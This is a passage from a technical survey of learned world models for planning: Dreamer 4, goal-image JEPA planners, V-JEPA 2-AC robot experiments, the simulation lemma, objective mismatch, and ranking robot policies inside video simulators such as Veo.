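| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
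| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | 0.7 |

Imagination training greatly improved results on the hard items but made no difference on the easy ones. It also cut the average time to reach the iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The agent was the first trained only on recordings to obtain diamonds, though it did so in just seven episodes out of a thousand.

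The last two columns isolate the effect of using the world model as a simulator, which raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. Starting the imitation policy from a network that had learned to predict video had already raised it from 0.6% to 16.9%. So for this item, the world model helped at least as much by improving the proposer as by evaluating its actions.

Dreamer 4 also did not work out the order of the tasks. During the test, it received a fixed list of 25 subtasks, starting with mining ten logs, crafting 20 planks and building a crafting table, and ending with mining a diamond. This list had a bigger effect than imagination training. The imitation policy built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes with task labels and 0.1% without them.

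The world model itself was good over short stretches. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. But the world model's context covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes changed by themselves.

The model can learn to predict the effects of actions even when recordings of actions are scarce. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap retrained it on all the video but with the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. On one measure of how well its predictions followed the actions, the model got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions, and on another it got the full benefit. When they gave it actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, its predictions still followed actions fairly well in two other regions that look very different, though it did need unlabelled video of those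 regions.

### Dreamer on physical robots

Dreamer 4 has not had a comparable hardware test, because no physical robot used its world model. The model was trained on 180 hours of robot video, and people could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects and flip over a bowl.

An older version of Dreamer did learn on real machines. *DayDreamer* (2022) reports that four robots learned walking, handling objects and navigation from scratch, with the same settings for all four and no hand-built simulator. A wheeled robot learned to drive to a goal position from camera images alone, although a single image did not always show which way it was facing. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), the model had the same structure as in the simulated tasks. The experiment shows that imagined practice can reduce the number of real trials to what a physical robot can manage. But these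 robots still learned by trial and error, which is acceptable only when a failed attempt does little damage.

### Planning towards a goal image

Dreamer needs rewards, and it has to practise each new task before it can perform it. A goal-image planner needs neither rewards nor practice. It learns from recordings of observations and actions, with no information about what anyone was trying to do. To reach a goal, it encodes the current camera image and the goal image as latent states. The cost of a plan is the squared distance between its predicted final state ẑ_H and the goal state z_g:

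cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

The planner searches for the cheapest plan with the cross-entropy method, and replans after carrying out some or all of it.

Most of these models are *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), a design that the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA predicts the next latent state without reconstructing the image, so it can ignore unpredictable details that do not matter for the task, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. But without reconstruction, it needs another way to prevent collapse.

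*DINO-WM* (2024) prevents the encoder from collapsing by keeping it fixed. Its encoder is DINOv2, a vision network already trained on 142 million images, and it trains only the part that predicts the next latent state. The same model can plan from one starting position to several different goal images.

*LeWorldModel* trains the encoder and the predictor together, with a loss of two terms:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z), with λ = 0.1

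The second term projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. If all the latent states were the same, every projection would be a single spike, and the penalty would be large. An earlier model, PLDM, also trained its encoder, but its loss had seven terms, and the weights of six of them needed tuning.

The main test is Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The three models learned from 20,000 expert episodes. *LeWorldModel* succeeded in 96% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. *LeWorldModel* is small, with 15 million parameters, and represents each image with 192 numbers. It found a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

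These success rates are for goals close to the start. In each test, the start and goal came from the same recorded episode, 25 steps apart, and the agent had 50 steps to reach the goal. Every goal was therefore reachable, and the route passed through situations like those in the training data. The rates also apply only to the fixed amount of search used in the tests.

Results on other simulated tasks were mixed. *LeWorldModel* did better than the other two at moving a two-jointed arm to a target and slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube. It came last in the simplest task, walking from one room to another through a door. A simple formula could recover the agent's position from its latent state as accurately as from PLDM's, so the problem must be in the predictions or in how the planner used them. The distance measure may be one cause. An agent at the wall is close to a target on the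 other side, but it may have to walk away from the target to reach the door. Latent distance may reflect the straight line or the walk, depending on what the encoder learned.

*LeWorldModel* also tested training the model to reconstruct images, which lowered the success rate on Push-T from 96% to 86%. This is compatible with the DreamerV3 result, although the effect appears to be the opposite. Reconstruction is Dreamer's main protection against collapse, while *LeWorldModel* already has another one, so the extra loss may only fill the latent state with visual details that the task doesn't need.

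### Goal images on a real robot arm

V-JEPA 2-AC is the best-documented test of this design on real robots. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting their latent states. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict how the latent state changes when a robot arm moves. They trained this network on less than 62 hours of robot video, including failed attempts, from a public collection. Each action is seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening.

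The training loss adds the error of single-step predictions from real frames to the error after two steps in a row, where the model's first prediction is the input for its second. Training the model with its own predictions as input makes errors build up less in rollouts.

The team then ran the model on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that had learned to imitate from over a million robot recordings and from the whole of the public collection. Each success rate covers 20 trials, ten in each laboratory:

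| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Planning in the model clearly beat imitation on most of the tasks that involved objects, though the exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few trials. Robots succeeded more often at picking up and placing an object than at grasping alone, even though the first task includes the second. This suggests that the trials for different tasks were not equally hard.

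Planning in latent states had a practical advantage over planning with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that the team adapted to the same robot data. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, which is still slow for a robot. Cosmos took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidate plans, and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object.

The search in this comparison looked only one step ahead. That works for reaching, where every good move brings the gripper closer to its position in the goal image, but not for moving a cup, because the arm first has to travel to the cup, which doesn't bring the cup closer to its destination. Assran and colleagues solved this by giving the robot three goal images in turn, showing the cup in the gripper, the cup near its destination and the cup in place. It had four steps for the first image, ten for the second and four for the third.

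People supplied the long-range plan here, as they did with Dreamer 4's list of subtasks. The model and the search could carry out each part in an unfamiliar room, with objects that were not in the training data. Imitation was much worse at this, but carrying out the parts is a smaller achievement than planning the whole task.

The model was also sensitive to camera position, because it has to infer from the image which direction is "forward" for the arm, and the arm's base is often out of view. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one test where the correct move was 10 cm, the best-scoring action had the right direction but only about half the length. An error like this is harmless when the system replans after every action, since the arm gets there in a few more moves, but it would matter more for an action that can only be tried once.

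### Longer plans in 2026

More recent work tries to extend the range of these planners. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the design to self-driving cars, lists several approaches, including planning at more than one level of detail and updating the model while planning.

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) instead improves the proposer. Its model learns to generate actions as well as to predict the next latent state. It can directly execute the actions it generates, or generate several and use its predictions to choose between them. Compared with earlier JEPAs, the average success rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks whose goal was 100 steps away. Planning was also 32 times faster.

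The 96% on Push-T and the low starting points of 28.6% and 10.9% show that goal-image planners did well when the goal was 25 steps away and badly when it was 100 steps away. The gains of Fu and colleagues also fit the MuZero results, where a well-trained proposer accounted for most of the competence and the search added to it. Candidates drawn from a bell curve are good enough for short arm movements, which supports the first premise of the simple case for planning with little compute, but for longer tasks the proposer needs its own training.

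### Comparison with MuZero

| | MuZero | Dreamer | Goal-image planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Rewards, values and the policy | Observations, rewards and whether the episode continues | The next latent state |
| Where the score comes from | Predicted rewards and values | Predicted rewards and the critic | Distance to the goal image |
| When the search happens | In training and usually before each move | No search; the policy practises on imagined rollouts in training | Before each action or short series of actions |
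| New goals without retraining | No | Only among tasks it has practised | Yes, if an image can show the goal |

The last row follows largely from the first. The corridor robot's value-equivalent model predicted the wrong rooms but the right values, and it became useless when the kitchen's reward fell. A Dreamer model of the same building would predict that turning left leads to the kitchen or the cupboard with equal probability. Given the new reward, the robot would still have to practise, but it could do so in the model and learn to turn right without any real trials. A goal-image planner would need only a photograph of the office.

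That flexibility has a drawback, because distance to an image is a crude score. Dreamer's reward can depend on anything that happens along the way, and its critic can estimate consequences far beyond the end of the rollout. A goal-image planner's score depends only on the final predicted state, so it leaves out damage that is outside the image or comes later. For the agent on the shared server, the goal image would be a disk with enough free space. Deleting the files and compressing them both lead to that image, which doesn't show whether somebody still needed the files.

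## Fidelity: how prediction errors become wrong decisions

A planner can choose badly even if its score covers everything that matters, because the predictions it scores may be wrong. Researchers call the match between predictions and what happens *fidelity*, but use the word for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of fidelity

Suppose a model starts from a real state and predicts H steps ahead, while the real system goes through the same actions. One common measure of error is the average squared distance between the predicted states ŝ and the real states s:

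error = (1/H) Σₜ ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖², for t = 1 to H

With H = 1, this measures *next-step accuracy*, which most training aims at. With a larger H, it measures *rollout accuracy*. *Visual realism* is how closely predicted frames resemble real video, whether or not they show what would have happened. *Faithfulness to the action* means that the prediction changes with the action in the same way the real outcome does.

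A world model can be accurate in some respects and wrong in others. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model much like Dreamer 4's on 200 simulated control tasks. Some of its rollouts looked convincing but were wrong. In Pong, the ball could jump back into play after a point. In an unfamiliar maze, the model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls from a maze in its training data.

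Other predictions hardly depended on the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among recorded clips. If the prediction error barely rises, the model is only a video generator. Such a model can still predict recordings accurately, because a player's next move is often obvious from the screen. But it predicts much the same outcome for every candidate action, so a search cannot use its predictions to choose between them.

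Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, draw a related distinction between what tended to happen in the recordings and what would happen if the agent took a given action. Suppose the shared server's administrators deleted files only after asking their colleagues, but the log doesn't show that they asked. Nearly all the logged deletions would be safe, so a model could predict the log perfectly and still underestimate the risk for an agent that deletes without asking. Yu and colleagues also point out that fidelity is well defined only relative to particular policies and outcomes.

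### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, converts a model's error per step into the largest error it can cause in the value of a policy. It assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and describes the model's error with two numbers:

- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward, in any state and under any policy.
- ε_T is the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of the next state, summed over all next states. Probability that is missing in one place turns up in another, so ε_T/2 is the share that the model puts in the wrong place.

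If V is the real value of a policy and V̂ its value in the model, then

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The second term contains a square because the model can make an error at each step within the effective horizon, and each error can affect all later rewards.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this bound is often far too high. It adds newly misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead keep track of the *overlap*, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree:

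1. At the start, both are in the same state, so the overlap is 1.
2. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ is left.
3. Within the overlap, the reward is wrong by at most ε_R. Outside it, the reward can be wrong by as much as 1.
4. Adding this up over all steps, with discounting, gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

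No lower bound is possible. Take a machine that earns 1 at every step forever, and a model in which it has a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. Here ε_T is 0.02 and ε_R is 0, and the error in the machine's value equals the bound exactly:

| γ | Effective horizon, and highest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound | Tight bound as a share of the highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
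| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 0.997 (Dreamer) | 333 | 1,108 | 256 | 77% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

The loss can be twice as large when the planner picks the best policy in the model, because the model may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue the one the planner picks. With γ = 0.99, that allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100. So a model that places 99% of the probability correctly at every step gives practically no guarantee over a hundred steps.

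The loss is guaranteed to be at most 10% of the highest return if the model misplaces no more than about 0.6% of the probability per step when γ is 0.9, or 0.05% when γ is 0.99. A horizon ten times as long therefore requires roughly a tenth of the error per step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound in reverse to calculate how far ahead a planner can safely look with a given model.

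This is the worst case, in which every error leads to a state with no rewards and no way back. Many real errors are milder, and replanning can correct them.

### When a model's errors become its inputs

*Compounding error* usually refers to the growth of errors over a rollout, but the term covers two different processes. In the machine example, the model is equally accurate at every step, and the total error grows only because a rollout that has gone wrong stays wrong.

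The lemma assumes that the error per step never exceeds ε_T in any state. A neural network may not satisfy this with a small ε_T, because in a rollout each prediction is the input for the next. A slightly blurred image, or an arm halfway inside a table, resembles nothing in the training data, so the next prediction is likely to be worse than it would have been from a real state. If 1% of the remaining correct rollouts go wrong at each step, 74% are still correct after 30 steps, but only 18% are if that rate starts at 1% and grows by a tenth with every step.

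*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) considers long rollouts especially fragile in tasks with a lot of contact, where the dynamics change abruptly. An error of a few millimetres can determine whether a gripper touches a cup or misses it, and every later prediction depends on which occurs.

One remedy is to train the model on its own predictions, as the V-JEPA 2-AC team did. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, give the usual loss, which has the same form as the error formula above. The model starts from a real state x₀, and each later prediction builds on the one before:

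x̂ᵢ₊₁ = x̂ᵢ + Δt · f(x̂ᵢ, uᵢ)

Here u is the action, Δt is the length of a step, and f is the network. This trains the network to handle slightly wrong inputs, but it doesn't by itself stop an error early in a rollout from affecting everything after it.

Taking fewer, longer steps helps with both processes. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a model that predicts a robot's future in many short steps with one that covers the whole interval in a single step. The short-step model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the single-step model was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. The longer step loses some detail, but the model never has to use its own output as input.

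### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Another problem is that training usually makes a model's predictions accurate on average, whereas a planner needs a model that leads to high rewards. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem *objective mismatch*.

Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 models of Cart Pole and 2,400 of a simulated running animal. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to achieve higher rewards, but accuracy on data from the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward. They then took a Cart Pole model that achieved a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the test data slightly improved.

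*Reinforcement Learning* points out that a model of limited size may learn to predict the background of an image and neglect a small moving object, because the background has more pixels and so contributes more to the average prediction error. The object may be the only thing in the image that matters for the next action.

Longer training rollouts don't remove the mismatch. Lutter and colleagues found that planning worked best after training on rollouts of three to five steps, although their planner looked more than 50 steps ahead. With much longer training rollouts, prediction error kept falling, but reward also fell in two of the tasks.

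Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a striking case while reproducing *LeWorldModel*'s results on the task of walking from one room to another. He compared the released model with two of his own. The errors below are relative to a forecast that nothing moves, which would score 1:

| Next-step error | Success, goal 25 frames away | Success, goal 100 frames away, 50 steps allowed | Same distant goals, 150 steps allowed |
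|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.41 (released model) | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

More accurate models succeeded more often for near goals, but the least accurate model was by far the best for distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, the other two tended to overshoot and finished farther from the goal on average than an agent moving at random. The cause is unclear because there were only three models, and the least accurate one also used a single past frame where the others used three. Still, choosing the model with the lowest next-step error would have meant choosing a bad one for distant goals.

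*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys proposed remedies for objective mismatch. One is to train the model to predict values correctly, as MuZero does. Yu and colleagues argue that the same problem has recurred in recent work on video-generating world models, which has not used these remedies.

### Errors that change the decision

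*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests whether the part of the state an error affects matters more than the error's size. An agent in an eight-by-eight grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter for the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, which include a colour and the positions of two moving objects, have no effect on the task.

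They weight the error in each number j by its relevance wⱼ:

decision-relevant error = average of (1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²

The weight of number j measures how much the best achievable value changes, on average, when only that number changes. The weights add up to 1, and the six irrelevant numbers have weight 0. If all 12 numbers have the same weight, the formula gives the total error.

Wang and colleagues made 48 models by adding noise to an exact simulator, using different amounts for the decision-relevant and irrelevant numbers, and also trained seven neural networks. Across all 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success.

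Two of the noisy models had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. With the first, which had noise only in the irrelevant numbers, the agent reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as with the exact simulator. With the second, which had most of its error in the relevant numbers, the agent succeeded 37% of the time.

Relevance depends on the task. In a changed version of the task, where the colour showed which of two goals was safe, noise in the colour cut success from 97% to 82%. The same amount of noise in a different number, which was irrelevant to the task, still did no harm.

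The correlation is strong partly because the planner uses only the six relevant numbers. It also comes mostly from the 48 noisy models. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven trained networks. The network trained on the relevant numbers alone had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted from its training data.

Another network learned from 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. It never learned that the agent carries the key after picking it up, so it predicted that every plan that went through the door would fail. The agent never reached the goal, although the network's total error was no higher than that of noisy models with 97% success. Weighting the 12 numbers by relevance would not reliably expose this mistake, because the network is right about the key on most steps and wrong only when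 the agent picks it up.

The agent on the shared server could have the same problem. Suppose its world model predicts 20 numbers after each action, all between 0 and 1. Only two affect the choice between deleting and compressing: the probability that somebody loses a file they need, and the probability that compression works. The other 18 are things like processor load and network traffic. Model A is off by 0.1 on each of those 18 and correct on the other two. Model B is correct on everything except the probability that deleting loses a file somebody needs, which it predicts as 0.01 instead of 0.1.

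| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 18 × 0.1² / 20 = 0.009 | 0.09² / 20 = 0.0004 |
| Predicted value of deleting | −1 | 8.9 |
| Predicted value of compressing | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Choice | Compress (right) | Delete (wrong) |

Model B has less than a twentieth of Model A's total error, but it leads to the wrong choice. If only one in a thousand actions in the test data is a deletion, Model B's average error falls to 0.0000004. Model B would be better for a different task, such as finding a quiet hour for a large computation.

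The simulation lemma also gives the more useful model, Model A, the weaker guarantee. It counts a state with a slightly wrong processor load as a completely different state, so Model A gets almost the worst possible bound. Model B misplaces 9% of the probability when the agent deletes, which for γ = 0.9 allows a value error of up to 45% of the highest return. The bound reflects this mistake because it uses the largest error rather than the average. Model A would meet the value equivalence criterion and Model B would not, though only for this particular reward.

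Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, found something similar when language models predicted the results of actions in a simulated household. The models chose better when they had correctly predicted which actions were possible. Predicting more accurately which objects would come into view made little or no difference.

### Will larger models make the errors negligible?

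World models are still improving, so one might expect their errors to become too small to matter. There is some good evidence for this. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models of the same general design as V-JEPA 2-AC, with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, on 6,692 hours of actions from 12 kinds of robot. The rollout error in new scenes followed a formula:

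L(C) = E + A · C^(α − β ln C)

C is the computation used for training, and E is the error that more computation can't remove. The formula, fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters, closely predicted the errors of the two larger models.

Planning improved as well. Given a single image of the finished task, a real robot arm using the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded at grasping in 60% of trials, at lifting in 30%, and at picking up and placing an object in 21%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 67%, 50% and 27%. Zholus and colleagues found that lower rollout error correlated strongly with planning success. This is consistent with the results on objective mismatch, because the models that Zholus and colleagues compared shared a design and training data and differed mainly in size and length of training. The larger ones therefore probably improved on relevant and irrelevant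 details alike.

But the improvement is levelling off. For scenes with a real robot, the estimated floor is 0.218, and the formula puts the largest training run within about 3% of it. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more, and more varied, data. The floor also depends on the training method, since training on rollouts of ten steps rather than two lowered it. This error is in different units from the one in the simulation lemma, but it is falling too slowly to give the tenfold improvement that a tenfold longer horizon requires.

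Increasing model size alone also did not reliably improve success on tasks that required a detour. When the arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance, smaller models often beat larger ones, and one with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. Success rose steadily with computation only after the team trained the models on ten-step rollouts.

Larger language models also plan better, but some of their errors persist. *GAVEL* (2026) presents a system that checks a language model's plans against an explicit model of the world and repairs them. On 100 instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 38.6% alone and almost all with the system. The much smaller Qwen3-4B solved 2.4% alone and 75.2% with the system. Without the explicit model, even the stronger language models kept planning actions that were impossible at that point in the plan. Newer models probably do better on their own.

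Hansen and Wang think that hallucination in world models depends mainly on which situations the training data cover. Their evidence comes from a model with 350 million parameters, so it shows that coverage matters but doesn't rule out an effect of size. The server example supports them, though. No model, however large, can tell from a file's name and date whether a colleague still needs it. The model only has to estimate the risk at 10% rather than 1%, but it needs records of deletions that went wrong to do so. If 10% of deletions go wrong, the log has to cover 44 deletions before the chance that it contains no such records falls below 1%, whatever the model's size. A larger model may have learned from other servers that deleting files is risky, but then the accuracy of its estimate depends on how closely those servers resemble this one.

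## Fidelity measured: ranking robot policies inside learned simulators

Prediction error only indirectly shows whether a world model supports good decisions. Roboticists have a more direct test when the decision is which of several finished policies to choose. They run each policy inside the model, predict how often it will succeed, and compare the predictions with trials on a real robot.

The practical motive for ranking robot policies in simulators is to save human labor. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of OpenVLA, a robot policy whose evaluation took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real trials. Real trials can also break things, and nobody can put every object back in exactly the same place for the next policy.

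These tests bear on the second premise of the simple argument for efficient planning, that a model can score candidates without real trials. The candidates are whole policies rather than single plans, which makes the test easier.

### From a first frame to a success rate

The simulator is a video model that takes a robot's actions as input. A typical test goes like this:

1. The video model gets a real picture of the starting scene.
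2. The policy receives the picture and an instruction, and chooses its next movements.
3. The video model generates the frames that should follow from those movements.
4. The policy receives the newest generated frame and chooses again, until the time is up.
5. A person or a vision-language model watches the video and judges whether the task succeeded.

Repeating this from many starting scenes gives a predicted success rate for each policy.

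Some studies record the actions from a real trial and replay them all in the video model, so the policy never reacts to generated frames. This is easier for the model. If the real robot missed an object and tried again, the recording includes the second attempt, so the actions reveal part of the outcome. When the policy does react to generated frames, an error in a frame can also change the policy's next action.

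### Two measures of agreement

Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i and Pᵢ the predicted one, with averages R̄ and P̄ over all policies. The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the pairs come to lying on a rising straight line:

r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Pᵢ − P̄) / √[Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)²]

It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 for a perfect falling line.

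The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how much the model's ranking mistakes matter. For each pair of policies, the violation v(i, j) is 0 if the model puts them in the right order. Otherwise it is the real gap between them, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. The MMRV takes each policy's worst violation and averages these over the n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ v(i, j)

Take three policies:

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Worst violation |
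|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 45% | 0.10 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 0 |

The model wrongly ranks B above A, and the real gap between them is 0.10. So the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 = 0.07, and r is 0.94. Someone who trusted the model would pick B, which is ten percentage points worse than A. If the predictions for B and C were swapped, the model would rank the worst policy first, the MMRV would be 0.37, and r would be −0.39.

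The predictions in the table are also 18 points too low on average. Neither measure reflects this, because subtracting the same amount from every prediction doesn't change their order or the straightness of the line.

### The Veo study

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the method on unusually varied scenes and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

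The team started from Veo 2, Google's text-to-video generator, and trained it further on robot recordings until it could turn a picture and a sequence of robot poses into video. The robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras. The model generates all four views together, because an object hidden from one camera may be visible to another.

The eight policies were versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The team varied the positions of objects, the clutter around them and the backdrop. It also reworded, misspelled or translated some instructions and made others more or less specific. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated video lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded.

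The model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low.

The scenes in this first test resembled the training data. For the second, the team used an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to change the view from the overhead camera, and another version of Veo to fill in the other three views. It made four kinds of change:

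- a red, green or blue cloth in the background
- a small soft toy, 3 to 4 inches long, as a distraction
- a large soft toy, 10 to 12 inches long
- a new object for the robot to handle, such as a pink brush or a toy jeep

The team then recreated the edited scenes on real tables and ran five of the policies on them. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the model correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and a new object the most. Across the kinds of change, r was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. The predicted success rates were again too low.

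The videos also showed why the policy failed, which a success rate alone would not have shown. When told to put the brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana instead.

The model could also compare different policies on the same kind of change, and did this best for backgrounds and soft toys. All five policies did badly with new objects, so there was little difference to detect.

### Looking for dangerous behaviour

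The third use was safety testing. The team generated scenes that paired a hazard with an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. It left out obviously dangerous requests, like pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without simulation.

In one generated video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the team rebuilt both scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

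This is a good use of an imperfect simulator, because checking a false alarm takes only a little time with some props. But the study reports examples rather than rates, so it doesn't show how many dangers the model would miss. A search for dangerous behaviour can still be useful if it misses some, but a planner that relies on the same model to rule out dangerous plans may carry out the ones the model misses.

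Choromanski and colleagues list several limits. The model still has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. The eight-second videos are short, and generating consistent video from all four cameras for a minute or more remains a goal. People had to judge the results, and video generation needs to become more efficient.

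Contact is less of a problem in driving, because a car should touch only the road. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) say in *PlayWorld* that video models can already generate long, physically consistent driving scenes. Choromanski and colleagues cite GAIA-3, a driving model from Wayve, as a parallel use of edited scenes to evaluate safety. But to rank driving policies, a model must also follow each steering and braking command accurately, which realistic video doesn't guarantee.

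### Higher correlations in 2026

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, report the closest agreement. They tested a model called HF-WM on six policies from a public leaderboard, with 90 real sessions for each. The model received the first picture and the policy's sequence of actions, and GPT-5 judged the resulting videos. The correlation was 0.983, and the predicted success rates were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The MMRV was 0.002, entirely because the model predicted the same success rate for two policies when one had succeeded in one more real session.

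These numbers are impressive, but they come from only six policies, and a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for r at roughly 0.85 to 1. The average error is also smaller than the chance variation in the real success rates, which is about five points for a policy that succeeds in half of 90 sessions. This is possible because the model starts from the same scenes and replays the same actions as the real sessions, so it reproduces much of their chance variation. Predicting how a policy will do in new sessions would be harder.

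PlayWorld's test was more demanding in this respect, because its 18 policies reacted to the generated video. The policies had learned from demonstrations that varied in number and quality, so they failed in many different ways. Yin and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the model, and found a correlation of 0.877 between the two sets of results. Even a perfect simulator would not have reached 1, because a policy that succeeds half the time can easily score 40% or 60% in 20 trials.

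### Better video without better rankings

Most of these simulators generate frames as Dreamer 4 does, by removing noise in several passes, called sampling steps. Using fewer steps takes less compute, but Scardecchia and Yang (2026) found in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* that it can also reverse a ranking.

They used the set-up of WorldGym, an evaluation method from 2025, with three policies on 17 tasks and ten starting pictures per task. The policies acted inside five video models, which differed in how they compress each frame. Three of the models used compression trained only to reconstruct images. For the other two, the training also encouraged compressed frames that made it easy to predict the next frame or to infer the action between two frames. The table gives the correlation between predicted and real success rates over all 51 combinations of policy and task:

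| Training of the compression | Ten steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, original version | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, further training on robot video | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, with help from an earlier frame | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| As above, plus inferring the action | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| As above, plus predicting the next frame | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The test was meant to compare policies, but with two steps the three reconstruction-only models ranked the imitation policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA is better on the real robot. Their correlations within each policy changed much less, so they still separated easy tasks from hard ones about as well as before. The differences at ten steps are small compared with their uncertainty, and each figure comes from a single training run, but the drop at two steps is large.

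There is a strong reason to use fewer steps when planning, since one decision may require thousands of rollouts. But if a team checks its model at ten steps and then plans with two, the ranking it relies on may no longer hold.

The third row shows the objective mismatch found in smaller models. Letting the decoder copy details from an earlier frame brought the generated video closer to the real recordings in every condition tested, but didn't improve the agreement about policies.

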